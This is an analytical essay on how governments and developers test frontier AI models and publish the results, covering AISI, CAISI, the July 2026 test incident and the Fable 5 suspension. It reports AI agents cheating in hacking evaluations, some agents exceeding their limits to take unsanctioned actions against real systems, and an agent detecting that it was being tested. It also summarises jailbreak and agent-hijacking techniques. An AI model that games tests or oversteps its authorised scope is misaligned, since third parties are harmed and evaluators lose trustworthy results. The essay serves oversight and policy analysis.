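Besides giving a model more tokens, testers can let it attempt a task several times. *Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, combines larger token budgets with repeated submissions, sometimes after minimal feedback on whether an answer was correct. A hacker gets similar feedback whenever an attack fails. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might have to wait weeks for a laboratory result, so giving a model immediate feedback in a biological weapons test could exaggerate the danger. The testers have to decide how much feedback is realistic, and the developer has no special claim to decide for them.

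AISI now tests leading models at several computing budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model's performance has stopped improving as the computing increases. Such a minimum would be a better basis for a contract than a fixed number of tokens, which a new model could make obsolete within months. A shared minimum would also help institutes that negotiate separately with the same developers. An international network of ten members, including Britain, the United States and the EU, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

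### What counts as success, and when to stop

An agent may get the right answer in a way its testers did not intend, such as by finding the solution in a file they forgot to remove. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Testers have to decide how to score such runs. Suppose a model solves a task properly in 40 of 100 runs, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. Its score is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if it counts as success and 50 per cent if the testers discard the runs with cheating.

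It can be reasonable either to count or to exclude shortcuts that a model finds in a test. A shortcut that exists only because of a mistake in the test shows little about whether the model could hack a real company, but a shortcut through a real weakness may be just what an attacker would use. METR warned that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on its own grading choices. If a report gives only one score, readers cannot see that choice, even if the developer had no part in it.

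AISI often has another AI model grade open-ended answers against a list of points written by experts, and it checks that model's grades against those of human experts. A developer needs the list and some graded answers to make a serious objection to a result.

The rule for stopping a test can also distort the score. If a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and testers stop at the first success and report one success divided by the number of attempts, the reported rates would average about 16 per cent. This is three times the true figure, because an early success produces a very high rate. A developer that could end the test after a string of failures would instead get a lower score than it deserved. Testers can avoid both problems by fixing the number of runs in advance or by using a statistical method that accounts for early stopping. AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues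 testing where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. The tool can help testers save a limited allowance for the tasks that need it, but it cannot increase the allowance.

### Tests that developers cannot see

Governments keep many of their test questions secret because public questions may end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and the model may then answer from memory. In February 2024, the British trade association techUK (2024) wrote that AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and would publish selected results.

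In the US, the NSA's benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified. Besides keeping the score secret, classification protects the test itself, because a realistic hacking test may reveal flaws the agency knows about or methods it uses. A developer that saw the test might pass that knowledge on, even by accident.

Withholding test data is a more limited form of secrecy than classifying a benchmark, and NIST does it on its evaluation platform. A tester can publish the test format, the grading rules and a few sample questions, and withhold the rest. The developer then can't train on the real questions but can still object that the task is unrealistic or the grading unfair. If the benchmark is classified, the developer may not know enough about the test to raise these objections.

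Developers have good reason to want that chance, because testers make mistakes. Outsiders know about the configuration error in Zero Energy only because AISI published it. The NSA could make a similar mistake without any outsider finding out. Its threshold could also be too high. A dangerous model would then escape early review, and the developer would have no reason to complain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a paper on strengthening the order, warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith". That warning also applies to a benchmark whose results outsiders have to take on trust.

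The stakes are fairly low while the framework is voluntary, because a developer whose model wrongly qualifies can decline the review or accept it and lose up to 30 days. If Congress made official approval a condition of release, as Senator Schiff proposes, a company could be unable to release a product because of a test it had never seen, and the case for a right of appeal would be much stronger.

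That right would not require publishing the questions. A few of the developer's staff with security clearance could examine disputed items, or a cleared outside expert could repeat part of the test. The NSA could also retire questions that no longer reveal anything sensitive and publish the benchmark's error rate, which it has less reason to hide than individual questions.

Even if a test is classified, a developer could learn roughly where its threshold lies by asking the government whether several successive versions of a model are covered. The NSA could limit the number of requests or change the questions between them, but changing the questions would make models harder to compare.

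### When a private firm writes the test

Governments do not always write their own tests. Scale AI, an American company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, made the DualChem benchmark in partnership with CAISI. Through such a partnership, a government office can get specialist questions without hiring a large scientific staff.

It also gives Scale AI, which works for AI developers, advance knowledge of a government test. In June 2025 Meta, which trains its own models, agreed to buy 49 per cent of Scale AI. This is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that anyone has misused the questions. CAISI could reduce the risk by adding questions Scale AI has never seen and barring the company from using any DualChem material in the training data it sells. If a model then did much better on Scale AI's questions than on equally difficult new ones, CAISI would have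 reason to investigate.

When several organisations rely on one supplier, its mistakes can also affect them all. Anthropic uses outside partners to create and help run some of its hacking tests because they offer a wider range of scenarios than it could build alone. One supplier, Irregular, has tested models for both Anthropic and OpenAI and has worked with AISI on computing budgets. When a fault in Irregular's set-up exposed OpenAI's models to the internet in July 2026, Irregular told OpenAI of related incidents at other developers that had used the same environment, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*.

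### The AISI tests of July 2026

AISI's own tests from 25 to 28 July show how responsibility for an environment can be divided. The institute ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the ranges. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, all 19 unsanctioned actions in the 122 runs came from two of the seven models.

| Models | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
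|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The other five models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence that they are safer. They averaged about nine runs each, and no incidents in nine runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 28 per cent. Some agents also found and reused material that earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not fully independent. The figures show that two models could behave this way under these conditions, but they are a poor basis for ranking the seven.

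The agents were deliberately given internet access, which OpenAI says was meant to let them find their own tools and bring the test closer to a real attack. AISI built the task, wrote the instructions and monitored the machines, and the developers let it switch off their hacking filters. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

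AISI accepted much of the responsibility. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no live monitoring designed for this kind of test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, but some agents crossed the limits even with correct instructions. The instructions did not tell agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well.

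The developers were responsible for that training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the summer's incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to its models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The document also covers three earlier incidents in tests run with Irregular, in which Anthropic believed the environment was sealed but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic found it only after starting a review on 23 July.

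AISI opened its test environment deliberately, while Irregular did so by mistake. In both cases, the developer supplied a model with fewer protections and someone else ran the network around it. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* notes that developers generally set the test conditions and that no independent regulator checks whether the environment is safe. This is a fair criticism of contracts between companies. A government institute at least answers to ministers and Parliament, but that did not give AISI better monitoring in July.

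### Who sets the conditions now

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, supported the work, and AISI could then resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access for each test that needs it.

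The developers made changes too, and some of these apply to their testers. OpenAI said it would review its arrangements for outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and had resumed them by 31 August. It has asked every organisation that tests those models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

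- By default, the environment has no internet access and connects only to the model's own interface. Testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Testers try to find weaknesses in the environment before they begin, and confirm that the task can be solved.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model goes outside those limits.

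Anthropic may allow internet access for an unreleased model, but it first works with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. The July tests are a strong argument for that check, but it also gives the company a say in a decision that AISI used to make for itself. A government tester may also have to reveal something about a secret task to get approval.

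Most of these practices make tests safer without changing what the tests can find, but two can affect the results. Without the internet, an agent cannot look up a recent software flaw or download a tool, so testers may underestimate what a real attacker could do. Telling an agent exactly where to stop also changes the test, because the agent no longer has to work out the limits itself. Tests with and without stated limits are both useful, as long as testers report which kind they ran.

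Simulations can replace part of what is lost. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The suppliers were simulated, so no real person was at risk. However, a model may behave differently if it recognises a simulation, and the clues that reveal one are hard to hide. In an AISI experiment in April 2026, an agent in a sealed environment worked out the names of the institute and one of its staff.

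AISI had paused its riskiest hacking tests when Mythos 5.1 launched, so it had less to offer Anthropic before the release. But the pause cannot have ruled out all pre-release work, because AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra at about that time. The overlap in dates also doesn't prove that the pause influenced Anthropic.

*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, places responsibility mainly on the organisation that runs the test. It is addressed primarily to the senior leaders who authorise such work. It tells them to rehearse an emergency shutdown and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Before switching off its filters, a developer could reasonably ask for proof of that rehearsal without needing to see the test questions.

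An independent check is harder to arrange. After the July tests, AISI and Anthropic both said they planned to have METR review what had happened. METR has the technical knowledge, but it also depends on developers for access to their models, and it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. Alternatively, a government security agency with no operational use for the model could inspect the environment before a test.

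## Who may publish the results

A government that controls how a test is run may still be unable to publish the result. The published British and American agreements leave open who may report a finding, so this is settled in contracts that outsiders cannot read. The tester may issue its own report, as AISI did in December 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer may summarise the test in its system card, the report it publishes with a new model. Readers can compare the two accounts if both are published, but if neither is, only the two parties know the finding, as happened with most of CAISI's evaluations.

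### Rights over a report

| Right | Good reason for it | What it can do to the finding | Limit a contract could set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual check | Testers can misunderstand a model or its settings | Little, if the testers decide which corrections to accept | A few working days |
| Redaction for security | An attack method or details about a pathogen could help a criminal | Removes evidence along with the danger | An agreed list of what may go, and a visible mark at each cut |
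| Delay | The developer needs time to fix a fault | Customers may have moved to the next model by then | A final date that nobody can extend |
| Veto | The test itself is classified | Readers see only what the holder of the veto can accept | Permission to state that the test took place |
| Choice of findings for the system card | The developer is writing its own document | Favourable results stand in for the whole test | The tester's right to publish its own summary |

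The milder rights can work like the stronger ones. If a factual check has no deadline, the developer can use it to delay publication, and a right to redact anything "sensitive" is close to a veto if the developer decides what the word means. A right can also affect a report without being used, because a tester that hopes for access to the company's next model may, before sending the draft, cut a sentence the company would dislike.

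Selective vetoes mislead readers about how common worrying results are, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose a government completes 40 evaluations, 10 of them with worrying results, and developers block publication of five of those. Readers see 35 reports and conclude that one evaluation in seven had worrying results, when the true figure is one in four.

### What AISI and CAISI have said about publication

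UK AISI set out some of its own publication rules in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which pools two years of research on more than 30 systems. "We do not label specific models or companies," the institute wrote in the appendix. Its graph of self-replication skills covers "Model A" to "Model E", and its comparison of resistance to attack covers "Provider A" to "Provider F". AISI names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that have introduced new kinds of defence, but does not link either to a test score. It also withheld its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

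AISI did not name the models or their developers because, it said, it wanted to show general trends and not to compare them. This leaves out information customers could use. AISI's experts took 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness, but more than seven hours to get past those of a second model released six months later. AISI also found a gap of more than tenfold between two recent models from different providers, and it attributes such gaps mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. Leaving out the names therefore protects companies that put in less effort and denies credit to those that put in more.

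Pooling also hides parts of the test protocol, because readers cannot tell which results came from which kind of access. AISI sometimes had access to models before release, or to versions whose safeguards differed from the public ones, and it tested later checkpoints of some models released before 2025.

Some findings are just as informative when pooled. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, so that result applies to each developer that took part, named or not. Many of the graphs also arrange results by the model's release date, so someone with a list of launches could guess some of the names.

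The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency, public understanding and trust as reasons for publishing. It adds that AISI also shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. Those recipients can presumably learn which model a finding concerns, while the public report gives only pooled results.

AISI does not anonymize models in all its reports. In July 2026 it published hacking scores for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro by name, and it has named closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in other reports on hacking. It may decide case by case whether to name a model, or it may be bound by its contracts.

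CAISI, now called CAISSI, has said less about its rules. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA hurried to obey President Trump's order to rename AI "super intelligence" across federal agencies. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. The page contains no promise to publish those evaluations, and an unclassified report may never be made public.

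### The American halt of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account, identifies one of those officials as Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Journal's unnamed sources described a pause while the government carried out the order. They expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

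The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also described a dispute over responsibilities, with some officials believing the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. Both motives may have contributed. That same week, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards, so customers could use the model while CAISI could not tell them what it had found.

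The order did not require officials to halt CAISI's reports. Budd (2026), in a letter about the halt, reads the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments made with the classified benchmark, but CAISI's own evaluations are separate from that process.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, sent the letter on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was vital and asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and keep American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. His office released the text four days later as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

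None of the reported reasons for the halt was a demand from a developer. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI only the week before. Officials higher up in government can order a testing office inside a department not to publish, and even a generous contract with a company does not prevent this.

### More than 40 completed, a handful published

NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST's list of the office's output, which goes back to 2024, includes about six. Some accounts of the halt give the impression that a large public archive had come to an end. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, incorrectly gives the figure of more than 40 as the number of evaluations already published.

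| What CAISI or its predecessor tested | Published | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| A model tested jointly with Britain before release | 2024 | American, closed |
| Several DeepSeek models | 30 September 2025 | Chinese, open-weight |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Chinese, open-weight |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Chinese, open-weight |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | Chinese, weights due within days |
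| GLM-5.3 | After its release on 14 August 2026 | Chinese, open-weight |

Only three of the six came out before the halt. The list may omit some reports, and one report can cover several models, but neither is likely to explain the difference between three and more than 40.

The public therefore lost less from the halt than those accounts suggest, since it had never seen most of CAISI's work. The list has no separate report on an American closed model after 2024, so the imbalance between American and Chinese models began well before June, though the halt removed the prospect that CAISI might correct it.

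Publication resumed within six weeks, at least for Chinese models. The office has also published guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring "uplift", which is how much a model helps someone with a task. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

### American scores in a report on a Chinese model

American closed models appear in the new reports for comparison. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model scores 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn known software flaws into attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scores 57.2 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38.1. CAISI switched off the three American models' system-level safeguards for these tests. In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI gave the leading American models' results in the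 text without naming the models.

CAISI's scores for Mythos Preview are therefore public, but they appear in a report on the model's Chinese competitor. The report does not cover Mythos Preview's weaknesses or whether its safeguards would hold against an attacker.

Officials and politicians have given several reasons for public reports on Chinese models. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) said CAISI's focus areas include tracking competition with China, supporting the adoption of American AI and protecting it from adversaries. In NIST's announcement of CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Budd made a similar argument about unsafe Chinese platforms. Publishing is also simpler in practice for open-weight models, because CAISI can download them without an agreement with the developer, whereas a contract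 may restrict what it can publish about a closed model.

These are good reasons to report on Chinese models, but they don't explain the silence about American ones. CAISI's list of tasks covers the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary" systems. The fear of misuse that the Journal reported in June applies more strongly to American models, because the most capable models were American. But that fear is hard to reconcile with CAISI's decision to publish Mythos Preview's hacking scores in July.

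An office that must both test and promote American AI has a motive to publish results that make competitors look weak. The GLM-5.2 report seems fair, though. CAISI said the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found it potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. If there is a bias, it is in which models get a public report.

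### Reasons to withhold a result

The best reason for secrecy is that some details would help an attacker. This justifies leaving those details out, as CAISI already does. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI graphed how often each model answered sensitive biological questions without printing the questions. For hacking requests, it said there were 30 and listed the kinds of activity they covered.

A score alone might still help a criminal choose a model. That risk is greatest if the model is on general sale with weak safeguards. It is smaller if only vetted organisations can use the model, or if a developer has already advertised similar scores.

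Deciding what to publish is harder when the test methods are classified. Exact scores on the NSA's benchmark could reveal what the agency can measure, but secrecy also hides its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency has both the expertise and the access to catch an error.

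The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities, and limits on their outside work mean they don't depend on developers' money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. This would take some extra time but provide a second opinion without publication. However, the centres already work for the agencies they would be checking, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

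Another reason for discretion is that a company that expects a headline may refuse to supply a reduced-safeguard version, and in a voluntary system the testers would then learn less. It is still unclear whether naming a model makes its developer less cooperative. AISI named both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in results it published in spring 2026. OpenAI went on supplying new models, while Anthropic left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1. The White House's objections to British testing may explain part of that difference.

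### Reasons to publish

Publication lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On its own private software test, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Customers of American developers rarely get such a correction from CAISI, because it has no recent public reports on those developers' models.

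Publishing results also lets outsiders check the testers. CAISI reported that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and token budgets. It also disclosed that its mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 would have been 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 21.4 per cent, but the joint report issued six days later gave it as 24 per cent. The gap is small and may come from a difference in set-up, but readers can ask about it only because both figures are public.

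Businesses that buy AI could use the results. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, to support evaluation when the government buys AI. A private hospital or power company has no such agreement, so it must rely on private testers or on what developers choose to publish.

Public results also give everyone a common baseline. Two developers' scores on the same benchmark can be honest and still mislead a reader who compares them if one developer allowed its model ten times as many tokens. A government office can remove that problem by running both models the same way, but only for people who see its results.

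On balance, the security arguments justify removing attack details and some classified results, but not withholding every report on a closed American model. The argument from cooperation is stronger than it may appear, because voluntary testers can lose access altogether. However, delaying publication or granting temporary anonymity would address much of that concern.

### Between a full report and silence

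Delaying publication is appropriate when a test finds faults that the developer can fix. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), so its own preparations need not take long. The developer of a closed model might need several more weeks to make repairs. Much longer delays make a report less useful, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. The two sides could agree on a publication deadline in a contract before the test begins, when neither knows whether the result will be embarrassing.

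Anonymity can also be temporary. AISI plans regular editions of its trends report, and each new edition could name the models left anonymous in the previous one. Most of those models would be out of date by then, so naming them would do little commercial harm. Researchers could compare AISI's results with what the developers had published about the same models. Customers would benefit less, though they would learn which companies had a record of weak safeguards.

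A public summary with a restricted annex works better for dangerous material. The summary would give the overall finding, the version tested and the limits of the test, and the annex the attack methods and full transcripts. Readers of the summary would still have to trust that it matched the annex. A few outsiders with security clearance could read both and state publicly whether the two matched, as long as neither the developer nor the government could edit that statement.

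A tester who cannot publish even a summary can still publish a bare record of the test, listing the model and version, the dates, the subject areas, any access the developer refused and anyone who had a right to change the report. None of this reveals how to carry out an attack. AISI came close to publishing such a record when it wrote in the Trends Report that it often had no access to fine-tuning, but it did not name the developers, so none of them had to explain why.

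A record of this kind from CAISI would have prevented the confusion over its 40 evaluations. CAISI could add each model after launch, to avoid revealing unreleased products, and leave out the subject of any classified test. Developers might object that the record would shame a company that allowed most of a test but refused one method, while a company that refused all testing would not appear. The record should therefore also list major models that launched without a government test.

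## What a finding leads to

Publishing a finding does not oblige anyone to act on it. A contract could require the developer to reply, fix the fault, delay the launch or allow a retest, and a statute could let the government stop the release. The published terms of British and American testing contain no such requirements.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks what would happen if the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 ran out while officials and a developer still disagreed about a weakness. Testers and developers can disagree about how serious a weakness is and how to fix it, and even an agreed fix takes time. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, but it would risk legal and financial retaliation.

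### The joint work of 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of safeguard testing with CAISI and AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and software for its user, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two new security flaws, which it first thought were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

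An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. CAISI had first judged the two flaws harmless, and if it had reported them that way, OpenAI would have had little reason to hurry.

AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, looking for ways round the company's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the launch of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. AISI could also switch off individual protections, and OpenAI suspended the system that bans suspicious accounts.

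The two teams met about once a week, and AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's configuration, because harmful material could get in or out without passing through moderation. Others led it to correct how it enforced its policies or retrain its filters. After each round of fixes, AISI attacked the improved version.

Anthropic gave both institutes models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on a less protected model and then refine it against the company's filters. The testers got past the filters with hidden instructions and with disguised or fragmented requests, and they built software that improved its own attacks. Anthropic patched some of the vulnerabilities individually. It redesigned the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have left related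 weaknesses open.

Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to include, and neither lists any finding that the company declined to fix. AISI confirmed that it had received in-depth access, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) endorsed the claim of concrete improvements. This is good evidence that a voluntary arrangement can produce real repairs, but it does not show how often that happens. The repairs also suited the companies, and neither account mentions a launch that was delayed by one.

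### The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable was the safeguarded version for everyone and Mythos the restricted one, as in the later 5.2 release. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak.

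The finding that led to the suspension came from another company, Amazon. Its researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials on Friday 12 June, the American broadcaster PBS reported.

At 5.21 that afternoon, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

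Anthropic complied but disputed how serious the weakness was. It said the letter gave no specifics and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. It later tested weaker models on the same material and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

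If those results are right, the attack in Amazon's report gave a criminal nothing new beyond what other models already offered. They are weaker evidence of what a determined attacker might have achieved by developing the technique further. Anthropic responds that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable's filters blocked as a precaution. CAISI has not published an assessment that would let outsiders judge.

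The administration said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse such systems, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of releasing Fable recklessly. Officials may also have had information they could not put in a letter.

Even so, export controls did not fit the problem, because an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign spy. Mythos 5 was also an odd target, since its partners already had a model with fewer safeguards and did not need to get past Fable's. The Commerce Department probably used export controls because they were already available, while the classified testing the president had ordered ten days earlier did not yet exist.

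A refusal may also have played a part. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, relays a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the directive, the company could at first choose whether to withdraw the model, but lost that choice after it refused.

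Anthropic wrote that government officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also warned that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if applied as a general rule, because no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

### The terms on which access returned

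Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that it could restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers got it back the next day. Mythos came back first although it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could approve each recipient.

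Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which inconveniences customers. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic, the company being tested, has given the only public account of CAISI's opinion. If CAISI thought that of the original safeguards too, the 18-day suspension is hard to justify on technical grounds.

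Anthropic also made commitments that went well beyond the fault Amazon had found:

- The US government would get expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff would work alongside the testers.
- Anthropic would notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and let them test the new safeguards it built in response.
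- It would set up research teams for shared government priorities and supply a significant amount of computing for government testing.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a common, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The weakness in one filter led to better terms for the American government in future tests. It is uncertain how much of this the government demanded. Anthropic said the commitments partly reflected existing work, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department. The early access was for American agencies, and two months later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement.

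The dispute also showed that there was no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed a scale with four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's technique would score near zero on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right.

A scale for scoring jailbreaks could make officials less likely to recall a model over a minor fault. However, Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so companies whose products would be rated on the scale are writing it. CAISI or AISI could score the same jailbreaks independently and publish any scores that differ from the companies' scores.

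### The request to limit GPT-5.6

The next intervention came before the model went on sale and without a legal order. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, wanted OpenAI to start by giving GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

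The reported reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios' source did not mention a failed test, so a developer can face a restriction because its model is powerful, even if nobody has found a fault in its safeguards. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June, and officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI said it had agreed at the government's request but did not think such a process should become the long-term default. It sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions while CAISI did further testing. On 7 July it announced that the public launch would be on 9 July.

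Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Fable had been under a legal order, so the government had something to approve in that case. OpenAI did not legally need permission, but the government had just taken a competitor's product off the market.

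*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer, so the scheme is voluntary in name only. The timing supports this, since OpenAI's preview began two weeks after the directive. However, Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so the company might have accepted some limits even without the action against Anthropic.

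### Who approves the partners

In July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating access to new models, which suggested that these interventions were becoming routine. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI had until then chosen the partners for their own restricted programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. Those lists would now need explicit government approval through a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle.

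The White House again denied that it approves releases, according to Quartz (2026). The claim about Gold Eagle's role rests on an unnamed source. The clearinghouse that the June order created also had the narrower purpose of helping developers and operators of critical infrastructure find and patch software flaws.

Still, officials had approved the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June, and the order describes developers helping the government choose trusted partners. It is unclear whether a company could give a model to a customer that officials had rejected, because no developer has publicly tried. DW noted that when Mythos returned, the administration had not revealed how it would vet organisations. A hospital left off the list would therefore not know whether it had failed a security check or had never been considered.

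### How often companies respond

Fable 5 and ChatGPT Agent are prominent cases. Stephen Casper, who has also argued for white-box access, and three colleagues searched more broadly for public responses to outside evaluations. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026, they collected reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026 and split them into separate findings.

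| What they counted | Number |
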